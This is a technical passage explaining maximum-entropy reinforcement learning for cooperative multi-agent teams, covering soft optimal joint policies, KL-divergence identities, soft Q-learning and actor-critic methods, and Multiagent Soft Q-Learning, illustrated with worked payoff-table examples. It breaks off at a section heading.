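# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in cooperative multi-agent games: soft optimal joint policies and KL-based policy updates

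## Learning as a team, entropy, and soft Q-learning for one agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. A weight, α, sets how much reward each unit of entropy adds. The best behaviour in a given situation is then a Boltzmann distribution over all the actions, rather than one fixed choice, and an action's probability grows exponentially with its value.

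In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and all receive the same reward. Typical test problems are a pair of simulated robot hands learning to catch an object, or a squad of units in the video game StarCraft. With the entropy bonus, the team's ideal random behaviour often requires the agents to coordinate their random choices, but in most applications each agent has to choose alone. Research therefore covers both the team's ideal distribution over combined actions and the training methods that bring separate agents close to it. Most of these methods work by reducing the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

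### Games with one shared reward

The standard model is the cooperative Markov game. In the version that Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, n agents act in an environment with finitely many states. At each step, every agent i sees the state s and picks an action aⁱ, and these actions form the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). Every agent then receives the same reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agents all aim to maximise the expected return, which is the expected sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1.

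A policy πⁱ gives agent i's probability for each of its actions in each state. A joint policy π gives a probability for each joint action. If the agents draw their actions independently, the joint probability is a product,

π(a | s) = π¹(a¹ | s) × … × πⁿ(aⁿ | s),

and π is a product policy. Plenty of joint policies are not products. Suppose two agents watch the same coin toss, and both go left on heads and right on tails. No pair of separate coins reproduces that behaviour, because separate coins sometimes send one agent left and the other right.

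With n = 1 the model is a Markov decision process, the usual setting for a single learner. A team can also be treated as a single agent that chooses joint actions, but this quickly becomes difficult as the team grows. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions in every state.

A second obstacle is that agents rarely see the full state. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, models this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent receives only its own observation at each step, so it usually benefits from remembering past observations and actions, and its policy maps that private history to an action. When every agent sees the state, finding the best policy takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, but for a Dec-POMDP Amato describes the worst case as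 "essentially doubly exponential". Amato also notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. A team therefore never needs a random final policy to maximise return, so any benefit of randomness must come from its effect on learning or on how well a policy copes with errors.

The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any helpful information, such as the true state, the other agents' policies, or an estimate of the value of joint actions. Once training ends, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term and uses it broadly, to cover any information or coordination during learning that is missing at execution. Most methods of this kind either split one joint value function into a part for each agent or train a central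 "critic", an estimator of joint value, which guides a separate "actor", or policy, for each agent. Either way, the agents choose their actions separately, so in a state that all of them can see, their joint policy is a product policy.

### A payoff table with three good answers

A small game from Liu and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. It has one state and one step, so the return is a single payoff. Two agents each choose A, B or C. If they both choose A, B or C, the payoff is 5, 10 or 20 respectively, and if their choices differ, it is −20.

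| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The best joint action is (C, C), but learning can also settle on other joint actions. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays its best response to the others (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, 2018), so no single agent can gain by changing its own policy. If either agent alone switches from (A, A) to B or C, the payoff falls from 5 to −20. So (A, A) is an equilibrium, although both agents would earn four times as much at (C, C). By the same check, (B, B) and (C, C) are also equilibria. Four more equilibria exist in which the agents randomise, but all have a negative expected payoff because randomising agents often mismatch.

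A team can end up at (A, A) if its agents favour A early in training. Suppose both agents play A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each. Against such a partner, A earns 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5 on average, while B earns −14 and C earns −12. An agent that improves its own average payoff therefore moves towards A, which makes A an even better reply for its partner. C overtakes A only when the partner plays C more than five-eighths as often as A. Liu and colleagues calculated exactly what happens from this starting point under MAPPO and HAPPO, two multi-agent versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and found that both converge to (A, A).

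### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a),

with natural logarithms throughout. For two actions, a fair coin flip has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.69, the largest possible value. A policy that plays one action 90% of the time has entropy 0.33, and a policy that always plays the same action has entropy 0. When agents choose independently their entropies add up, so two agents who each play A, B and C with equal probability have a joint entropy of 2 log 3 ≈ 2.20.

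The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) of a distribution p from a distribution q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let p be the fair coin, (0.5, 0.5), and q the lopsided policy, (0.9, 0.1). Then KL(p ‖ q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, while KL(q ‖ p) ≈ 0.37. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the order a training method uses matters a good deal for teams.

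### The soft optimal policy of one agent

Kappen in 2005, Todorov in 2007 and Ziebart with colleagues in 2008 had already explored decision problems that build in entropy. Later papers on maximum-entropy learning often cite Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, for the objective itself. Ziebart wanted to predict people's behaviour. Among all models that match certain measured features of that behaviour, the principle selects the one that is otherwise as uncertain as possible. He applied it to taxi drivers' routes, using more than 100,000 miles of driving data, and to pedestrians and players of multi-player games. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey presented the same principle in a companion paper, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Later work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers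 a person's goals from their actions, used the principle in the form that *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, in which the person acts as if maximising return plus an entropy bonus.

Replace the person with a learning agent and that description becomes an objective to train on:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ].

Researchers had three main reasons to want a stochastic policy: it explores more widely, it keeps several good solutions where a deterministic policy keeps only one, and it is more robust to errors in the agent's model or estimates.

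For finitely many actions, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, set out the solution in the form that matters here. Leaving the proof to the team version, it takes three equations. The soft Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of wherever it leads (Painter and colleagues work with a fixed number of steps and need no discount):

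Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ].

The soft value of a state is a smoothed maximum over its actions:

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a)/α ).

And the optimal policy is

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α ).

The first two equations together form the soft Bellman backup. An ordinary Bellman backup has max Q(s, a) in place of V(s), and the soft one approaches it as α shrinks to zero. For positive α, V(s) exceeds the best Q-value because it also includes the entropy the agent can collect, but the difference is at most α times the logarithm of the number of actions.

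We can check this with the payoff table. If agent 2's policy is fixed at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), agent 1 faces a one-agent problem with Q-values of −5, −14 and −12. With α = 1, the optimal policy plays A 99.9% of the time. With α = 10, it plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.53, 0.21 and 0.26, so it still plays C, the action the team needs, regularly. Its average payoff is then −8.7, worse than the −5 it would get from always playing A, but its entropy of 1.02 adds 10.2, which brings V to about 1.4.

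In games with more than one step, the backup adds future entropy to the value of earlier actions, which can change which action ranks highest. Painter and colleagues show this with a chain of ten states. In the first state, the agent can stop for a reward of 0.9 or move on. The reward for stopping shrinks with each later state, and reaching the end gives only 0.5. Stopping at once gives the highest ordinary return, but with α = 1, moving on has a soft value of 2.74, because each later state offers another choice and so adds entropy. Even an agent that optimised the soft objective perfectly would favour moving on, so more training does not fix the problem.

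### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

The equations define the soft optimal policy, but an agent that does not know the rewards and transitions in advance has to learn it from experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) proposed soft Q-learning, which estimates the optimal Q-values directly. The algorithm stores the agent's transitions and repeatedly moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), with V computed by the log-sum formula. The exact version of this iteration converges to the optimal soft values. When there are few actions, the agent can then sample directly from exp((Q − V)/α).

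Continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, make that last step hard because the sum becomes an integral and the resulting distribution is hard to sample from. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to turn random noise into actions by reducing the KL divergence between its output distribution and the target distribution. In a test with a point that could move to any of four equally good goals, the learned policy visited all four, while DDPG, a standard method that learns a deterministic policy, settled on one. The difference mattered more in a maze where one of two similar-looking passages was blocked. Every run of soft Q-learning found the open passage, compared with 60% of the DDPG runs.

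Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, evaluates the policy that the agent currently has and then improves it. Their follow-up the same year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, writes the steps with α explicit. In the evaluation step, the algorithm computes the soft Q-values of the current policy π, using

V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) ], with a drawn from π,

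which is the policy's expected Q-value plus α times its entropy. In the improvement step, it picks from some allowed set of policies Π the one closest to the Boltzmann distribution over those Q-values:

π_new(· | s) = the π′ in Π that minimises KL( π′(· | s) ‖ exp(Q(s, ·)/α)/Z(s) ).

Here Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the minimisation can ignore it.

Haarnoja and colleagues proved that, with finitely many actions and exact steps, no round lowers any soft Q-value, and repeated rounds converge to the best policy in Π. If Π contains every distribution, that policy is the soft optimal one. Π is usually a family of Gaussians, which are convenient for robots with continuous actions. For a team, the problem itself restricts Π, because agents that must choose separately can only realise product policies.

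Practical versions approximate the exact steps by training neural networks with a little gradient descent on each, so the proof no longer strictly applies. Even so, soft actor-critic reached higher final performance with less experience than earlier methods on simulated control benchmarks, and the follow-up paper used it to train a real four-legged robot to walk. Its performance was sensitive to α, which the follow-up tunes automatically.

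Later results have been more mixed. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, still count maximum-entropy learning among the leading approaches, but observe that most recent robot control work relies on PPO and similar methods, often combined with imitation learning. They trained soft actor-critic and PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path. Soft actor-critic learned quickly under simplified physics but failed every time under realistic physics, where PPO succeeded from the same starting point. Their explanation is that at critical moments only a narrow range of actions keeps the aircraft recoverable, while states from which it can no longer recover still give an entropy bonus because every action there is about equally bad.

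## The soft optimal policy of the whole team

If a single controller picks the actions of all the agents, the team is one agent whose actions are joint actions, and every single-agent formula still applies. The solution is the soft optimal joint policy, the best the team could do under the entropy objective if its agents could coordinate their random choices perfectly. Most methods for training separate agents use this policy as their target.

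### The shortfall of any policy is a KL divergence

Take a game with one state, and let Q(a) be the payoff of joint action a. The team wants the joint policy π with the largest value of E[Q(a)] + α H(π), where a comes from π. Define

Z = Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α),  V = α log Z,  π\*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z,

with sums over all joint actions. Taking the logarithm of the last formula and multiplying by α gives

Q(a) = V + α log π\*(a).

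This holds for every joint action, so the right-hand side can replace Q in the objective:

E[Q(a)] + α H(π) = Σₐ π(a) [ V + α log π\*(a) ] − α Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

= V − α Σₐ π(a) log( π(a)/π\*(a) )

= V − α KL(π ‖ π\*).

V does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. The Boltzmann policy π\* is therefore the unique maximiser, V is the largest value the team can reach, and any other policy falls short of V by exactly α times its KL divergence from π\*. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) does the same calculation for one agent in a slightly more general form, with a penalty for diverging from a reference policy. When the reference policy is uniform, this penalty reduces to the entropy bonus up to a constant.

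The identity holds for every joint policy, including product policies, which separate agents can carry out. Ranking product policies by the entropy objective is therefore equivalent to ranking them from smallest to largest KL(π ‖ π\*), and the best one has the smallest divergence. This is the reverse KL, because the agents' policy π is the first argument.

### The payoff table at four entropy weights

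In the game where matching on A, B or C gives a reward of 5, 10 or 20 and any mismatch gives −20, computing the soft optimal joint policy requires nine exponentials.

| α | (C, C) | (B, B) | (A, A) | All six mismatches | Average payoff | Entropy | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | 20.0 | 0.0005 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 0.842 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 18.2 | 0.54 | 20.9 |
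| 10 | 0.588 | 0.216 | 0.131 | 0.065 | 13.3 | 1.20 | 25.3 |
| 20 | 0.346 | 0.210 | 0.163 | 0.281 | 4.2 | 1.85 | 41.2 |

The relative probability of two joint actions depends only on the difference in their payoffs divided by α. The payoff of (C, C) is 10 higher than that of (B, B), so at α = 5 it is e^(10/5) ≈ 7.4 times as likely. Its payoff is 40 higher than that of a mismatch, so it is e^(40/5) ≈ 3,000 times as likely as any particular mismatch. At α = 20, that ratio falls to e^(40/20) ≈ 7.4, and because there are six possible mismatches, the team mismatches 28% of the time.

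(C, C) is the most likely joint action in every row. The formula depends only on the payoffs and α, so the early preference for A that traps MAPPO and HAPPO at (A, A) does not affect it. At α = 5, a team that always plays (A, A) scores 5 on the entropy objective, against a maximum of 20.9. The shortfall of 15.9 is α times the KL divergence of the team's policy from π\*, which is −log 0.042 ≈ 3.17 because π\* plays (A, A) with probability 0.042.

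A team that always plays (C, C) also falls short, by 0.86. It earns 20 on average with no entropy bonus, while the soft optimal policy earns 18.2 plus an entropy bonus of 2.7.

### Many states

With several states, the value of a joint action also includes what the team can earn afterwards. The optimal soft values satisfy the joint soft Bellman optimality equation,

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V\*(s′) ],  V\*(s) = α log Σₐ exp( Q\*(s, a)/α ),

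and the soft optimal joint policy is

π\*(a | s) = exp( (Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/α ).

Substituting the second formula into the first puts Q\* on both sides, so it is not obvious that a solution exists or that there is only one. To find it, we can start from any table of Q-values, compute V from it, compute new Q-values from V, and repeat. Haarnoja and colleagues give a short proof in their soft Q-learning paper that this converges to the same Q\* from every starting table, so the solution exists and is unique. The proof works unchanged for joint actions.

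Take two different tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let ε be the largest gap between them over all states and joint actions. Adding ε to every entry of Q₂ would make it at least as large as Q₁ everywhere. It would also raise V₂ by exactly ε, because

α log Σₐ exp( (Q₂(s, a) + ε)/α ) = ε + α log Σₐ exp( Q₂(s, a)/α ).

So V₁ exceeds V₂ by at most ε in any state, and swapping the tables gives the same bound in the other direction. The backup then multiplies V by γ and averages over next states, which leaves a gap of at most γε. Repeated backups therefore bring all starting tables to the same limit, which is the only solution. With γ = 0.9, 44 backups cut the initial error by at least a factor of 100.

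It remains to show that π\* beats every other joint policy. Let Vπ be the soft value of following some joint policy π throughout. The one-state identity, applied in state s with Q\* as the payoff, gives

E[ Q\*(s, a) ] + α H(π(· | s)) = V\*(s) − α KL( π(· | s) ‖ π\*(· | s) ).

The left-hand side is the value of following π for one step and π\* from then on. A team that follows π for good loses a further γ E[ V\*(s′) − Vπ(s′) ], so

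V\*(s) − Vπ(s) = α KL( π(· | s) ‖ π\*(· | s) ) + γ E[ V\*(s′) − Vπ(s′) ].

The same equation holds at s′, at the state after it, and so on. Substituting each into the one before gives

V\*(s) − Vπ(s) = α E[ Σₜ γᵗ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π\*(· | sₜ) ) ],

where the states s₀ = s, s₁, s₂, … are those that the team meets while following π. The right-hand side is never negative, so no policy does better than π\* in any state.

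Andrew Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the sum as a single KL divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) weights each state's divergence by how often π visits the state, so differences from π\* in states the team never reaches add nothing to the sum. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses the formula to bound how far a policy in training still is from the soft optimum.

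As a check, suppose the team plays the payoff table repeatedly with α = 5 and γ = 0.9. Always playing (C, C) loses 0.86 per round, for a discounted total of 0.86/(1 − 0.9) = 8.6.

### The same policy from probabilistic inference

A second derivation starts from the question of which actions the agents probably took if everything went well. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) develops the argument for one agent, and Liu and colleagues apply it to teams.

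Attach to each step a yes-or-no variable Oₜ, the "optimality" variable, and let its probability of being 1 grow with the reward:

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp( r(sₜ, aₜ)/α ).

This is a valid probability only if no reward is positive. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this, and doesn't change the best policy in a game of fixed length. In the payoff table at α = 5, the probability of O = 1 is then 1 for (C, C), 0.135 for (B, B), 0.050 for (A, A) and 0.0003 for each mismatch.

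Now suppose that the team picks a joint action uniformly at random and an observer learns only that O = 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the team played (C, C) is

1/(1 + 0.135 + 0.050 + 6 × 0.0003) ≈ 0.84,

which is the probability under π\*.

Over T steps, the probability of a trajectory τ of states and joint actions, given that every Oₜ is 1, is proportional to

p(s₁) Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)/α ).

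If the environment is deterministic, the action probabilities that follow from this are exactly those of π\*. If the environment involves chance, success is also evidence that the agents were lucky. The exact calculation then changes the transition probabilities along with the actions, and its backup becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log E[ exp( V(s′)/α ) ].

Suppose one joint action leads to a sure 10 and another leads to 20 or −20 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0 on average, but at α = 5 the formula values it at 5 log(½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴) ≈ 16.5, so a team that used these values would prefer it. Levine traces this to an implicit assumption that the agent has some control over how chance events turn out.

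The remedy is variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the closest one from a chosen family. Here the family contains the trajectory distributions that keep the environment's true dynamics and leave only the policy free:

q(τ) = p(s₁) Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ).

Write O for the event that every Oₜ is 1. Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives a lower bound on the probability of success:

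log p(O) = log E_q[ p(O, τ)/q(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(O, τ) − log q(τ) ].

The initial-state and transition probabilities appear in both terms on the right and cancel. Up to a constant, what remains is

E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ)/α − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ].

The bound multiplied by α is the expected return plus α times the entropy of the joint policy. Maximising the bound over π therefore solves the team's maximum-entropy problem, and the solution is π\*. Levine's derivation has no discount, but discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the game with probability 1 − γ after each step.

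Fixing the dynamics also makes the policy much easier to learn. Andrew Liu points out that the number of samples needed to learn the risk-seeking version grows exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), divided by α. He proves that a polynomial number is enough for the version with fixed dynamics.

The inference view explains why the bonus takes the form of an entropy, and it allows further restrictions on the family of distributions, such as requiring agents to act independently. It explains learning itself less well. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) argues that the popular framing falls short when the agent does not know the environment in advance, because the entropy bonus spreads out the agent's choices without regard to which of them would teach it the most.

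### Too many joint actions

A team faces two obstacles to using π\* that a single agent with a few actions does not. The first is that the sum in V(s) has mⁿ terms for n agents with m actions each, and each backup needs this sum for every possible next state. *ME-IGM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this exponential growth among the reasons why cooperative learning requires so much more exploration than single-agent learning.

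The growth affects data as well as computing time. Andrew Liu analyses a method that samples every state-action pair equally often, builds a model of the environment from the samples and solves the soft Bellman equation for that model. The number of samples in his guarantee is proportional to the number of state-action pairs, and for a team each pair contains a joint action. His method treats the pairs as unrelated, so a learner that exploited structure in the game, such as a value that splits into a part for each agent, could need fewer samples.

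### Correlated choices and two kinds of entropy

Separate agents generally cannot play π\*, even if they know it. At α = 5 in the payoff table, agent 2 plays B in 11.5% of all draws from π\*, but in 99.5% of the draws in which agent 1 plays B. To reproduce this correlation, agent 2 would have to know agent 1's choice, or both would need a shared random signal.

If each agent instead samples independently from its marginal policy, meaning its own action probabilities under π\* (0.043 for A, 0.115 for B and 0.843 for C), the agents choose different actions 27% of the time, compared with 0.2% under π\*. The average payoff drops from 18.2 to 8.9. At α = 10 it drops from 13.3 to −2.9. At α = 1 almost nothing changes, because π\* nearly always chooses (C, C).

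No positive α removes the correlation completely. If π\* were a product policy, then π\*(A, A) × π\*(C, C) would equal π\*(A, C) × π\*(C, A). Since π\* is exponential in the payoffs, that would require 5 + 20 to equal −20 − 20. In general, π\* is a product policy only when Q is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action.

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) uses an inference derivation that leads to a soft maximum over all joint actions. The paper notes that improving the policy is then no longer straightforward, because the Q-function shows how to improve the joint policy rather than each agent's own. Some methods train policies in which one agent's choice depends on another's, but most keep the agents independent.

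That choice also affects what "the entropy of the team" means. Wen and colleagues leave the joint policy unrestricted in their bound, and the bonus that comes out is the joint entropy H(π). Liu and colleagues restrict the family q to independent agents, and their bonus is the sum of the individual entropies, Σᵢ H(πⁱ). The two are equal for product policies. For any other joint policy, let πⁱ be agent i's marginal policy. Writing out the logarithms gives

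Σᵢ H(πⁱ) − H(π) = KL( π ‖ π¹ × … × πⁿ ),

which is positive unless the agents choose independently. For π\* in the payoff table at α = 5, each agent's own entropy is 0.53, so the sum is 1.05, while the joint entropy is only 0.54.

The two bonuses are therefore not interchangeable once agents can coordinate. If correlated policies could earn the summed bonus, the best policy in the payoff table would play only the three matches, with probabilities proportional to exp(payoff/(2α)). This is as if the entropy weight were twice as large, because agents that always match share one random choice and the sum counts its entropy twice. At α = 5, this policy would play (C, C) only 63% of the time and earn 15.6 on average, compared with 18.2 for π\*.

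In *Diffusing to Coordinate*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) state their objective with the joint entropy and give each agent its own diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. The probability of an action under such a policy has no formula that is practical to compute, so neither does the entropy. They therefore derive a lower bound on each agent's entropy and add the bounds, which relies on the agents acting independently.

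For independent agents, the KL identity holds with either form of the bonus and gives the value lost through lack of coordination. At α = 5, agents that sample independently from their marginals of π\* get an expected reward of 8.9 and an entropy bonus of 5.3, which total 14.1 when summed before rounding. This is 6.7 below V. Always playing (C, C) is also a product policy, and it falls only 0.86 short of V. Sampling from the marginals is therefore a poor way to approximate π\*, even though each agent plays each action exactly as often as under π\*.

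## Searching over joint actions: multi-agent soft Q-learning

MAPPO and HAPPO end at (A, A) in the payoff table because the agents initially favour A. In some games, ordinary random exploration is enough to drive the team away from its best joint action, even without this initial preference. In 2018, Wei and colleagues proposed Multiagent Soft Q-Learning, which aims to prevent this by making every agent search over joint actions.

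### How an exploring partner hides the best action

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this two-agent game:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A). Suppose agent 2 plays A with probability p. Agent 1 earns 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 on average from A, and −6p from B or C. A is better only if 9p − 6 > −6p, which means p > 2/5. A partner that explores uniformly plays A only a third of the time, so A averages −3 while B and C average −2. Both agents have the same payoffs, so both play A less, which makes A even worse relative to B and C. When p has dropped to 0.1, A averages −5.1 while B and C average −0.6.

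This is relative overgeneralization. Wei and colleagues define it as preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because each agent's part in the worse one does better against arbitrary partner actions. Zhu and colleagues trace the idea to work on cooperative co-evolution, in which several populations of candidate solutions evolve together. Agent 1 accurately estimates how A does with a partner who is still exploring, but the team needs to know how A does with a partner who also plays A.

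The tipping point depends on the size of the penalty. If coordinating on the best action gives a reward of M, one agent trying it alone gives a penalty of P, and everything else gives 0, the preference flips at p = P/(M + 2P). With M = 3, raising P from 6 to 60 moves this point from 0.40 to 0.49, and with no penalty it is zero. In the game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 20, C is still the best choice against a uniform partner, so the team goes wrong there only after an early lean towards A. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a closely related problem, the "shadowed" equilibrium. Its example is the climb game, where the best joint action gives a reward of 11 but an agent that deviates from it alone can bring the team a penalty of 30.

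### Policy gradients average over partners too

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Wei and colleagues proved that, in each state, the gradient for agent i is

Σ ∇πⁱ(aⁱ | s) Qⁱ(s, aⁱ), summed over aⁱ, with Qⁱ(s, aⁱ) = Σ π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s) Q(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ), summed over a⁻ⁱ,

where a⁻ⁱ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The full gradient weights each state by how often the team visits it. With a single state the proof is short. The return is the sum over joint actions of πⁱ π⁻ⁱ Q, and agent i's parameters affect only πⁱ, so the average over π⁻ⁱ stays where it is. Even a perfect joint Q-function does not remove it. If both agents start from uniform softmax policies in the table above, the gradient on agent 1's score for A is ⅓ × (−3 + 7/3) = −2/9, and on its scores for B and C it is +1/9 each.

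MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG, has a central critic that should help. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave the critic every agent's action as input, because the environment then looks stationary to it even while the policies change. Each agent has a deterministic actor μⁱ that acts on its own observation oⁱ. In the cooperative case its gradient is

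E[ ∇μⁱ(oⁱ) ∇Q(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ) ], with the gradient of Q taken with respect to aⁱ at aⁱ = μⁱ(oⁱ).

The algorithm samples a state and a joint action from a buffer of past experience, replaces agent i's action with the one its current policy would choose, and shifts that action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. The partners' actions stay as recorded, including exploration noise and choices from outdated policies. Wei and colleagues point out that this is another way of averaging over partners' actions. They write the critic as the optimal Q-function, whereas Lowe and colleagues train it to evaluate the agents' current policies, but the objection applies in both cases.

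### The algorithm

When actions are few and discrete, a team with a good joint Q-function can look up the best joint action, and each agent can take its own part of that action. This lookup isn't possible when actions are continuous, so Wei and colleagues use soft Q-learning to search for a good joint action. The team starts with a high α, so that its policy covers the whole joint action space, and then lowers α until the policy settles on one joint action.

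The central critic is a soft Q-function of the state and the joint action. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), as for a single agent. V now involves an integral over all joint actions, which Haarnoja and colleagues estimate from M actions drawn from some known distribution q:

V(s) ≈ α log [ (1/M) Σⱼ exp( Q(s, aⱼ)/α ) / q(aⱼ) ].

Dividing by q corrects for the actions that q draws too often.

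Each agent also has a sampler like the one in single-agent soft Q-learning, except that it outputs a joint action. With two agents and one number per action, agent 1's sampler outputs two numbers, one for agent 1's action and one for its partner's. The sampler takes random noise and the agent's own observation as input, and training reduces the KL divergence of its distribution from the soft optimal joint policy under the current critic.

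The sampler's probabilities have no convenient formula, so the algorithm uses Stein variational gradient descent, which needs only samples. It moves each sampled joint action a in the direction

Δ(a) = E[ κ(a′, a) ∇Q(s, a′) + α ∇κ(a′, a) ],

where a′ is another sample, the gradients are with respect to a′, and κ is a kernel that is close to 1 for nearby actions and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term moves a up the slope of Q, measured at a and its neighbours. The second pushes a away from its neighbours, with a strength proportional to α, so the samples spread out. The chain rule then turns these movements into changes in the network's weights. Haarnoja and colleagues note that without the kernel the update would climb to a single best action, much as DDPG does.

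This update moves the partner's action along with the agent's own, so the search can find a good joint action even if the partner rarely plays its half. In the discrete table above, the soft optimal joint policy at α = 1 puts 83% of its probability on (A, A), although A is each agent's worst choice against a partner that acts uniformly at random.

To act, each agent draws a joint action from its sampler, performs its own part and discards the rest. Each agent needs only its own observation, so execution is decentralised. However, the agents are then sampling independently from the marginals of π\*, which works poorly when α is high. The method therefore depends on lowering α, from 1 to 0.001 in the published experiment.

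### The Max of Two Quadratics game

Wei and colleagues tested the method on a game with one state and two agents, each of which picks a number between −10 and 10. The coefficients they print would put both peaks of the reward at (5, −5), which contradicts their own text. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same game and give consistent positions. If the agents choose x and y, the reward is the larger of

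f₁ = −0.8 [ ((x + 5)/3)² + ((y + 5)/3)² ] and f₂ = 10 − (x − 5)² − (y − 5)².

The lower peak is broad, with a reward of 0 at (−5, −5), and the higher peak is narrow, with a reward of 10 at (5, 5). The formula gives a reward that rises towards the lower peak over about 79% of the joint action space, including the natural starting point (0, 0).

The game tests escape from a poor local optimum more than it tests relative overgeneralization. Against a uniformly random partner, playing 5 gives an average reward of −3.9 and playing −5 gives −5.2, so averaging over all partner actions would favour the better peak. Agents get stuck at the worse peak when they start near 0 and adjust in small steps. Against a partner at 0, playing −5 gives a reward of −2.2 and playing 5 gives −11.1, and −5 remains the better reply until the partner's action passes about 1.3.

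Training lasted 150 epochs of 100 steps. α stayed at 1 for the first 100 epochs and then fell to 0.001 over the next 15. Because the experiment multiplied rewards by 0.1, this schedule is equivalent to lowering α from 10 to 0.01 on the original payoffs. Over 50 runs, Multiagent Soft Q-Learning reached the better peak 72% of the time and MADDPG never did.

An exact version of the algorithm would not have failed in the other 28%. The soft optimal joint policy puts roughly 30% of its probability on the slopes of the higher peak at α = 10, and practically all of it there by α = 0.01. The failures must therefore come from the learned critic and samplers. One likely cause is that the Stein update is local, so once α is low, it exerts almost no pull across the valley on samples near the wrong peak.

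Wen and colleagues had less success with the method. They found that it had only a "small chance" of reaching the better peak, and that its results were extremely sensitive to how and when α falls. *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2019) reports the same sensitivity. Both groups were presenting rival methods, and both trained for fewer steps (8,750 and 5,000) than the 10,000 that Wei and colleagues ran before they began to lower α. Their results are therefore weak evidence against the original schedule, but they show that the schedule matters a great deal. Amato writes that MADDPG, the baseline, is no longer widely used, though its central critic is.

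### Ties between joint actions

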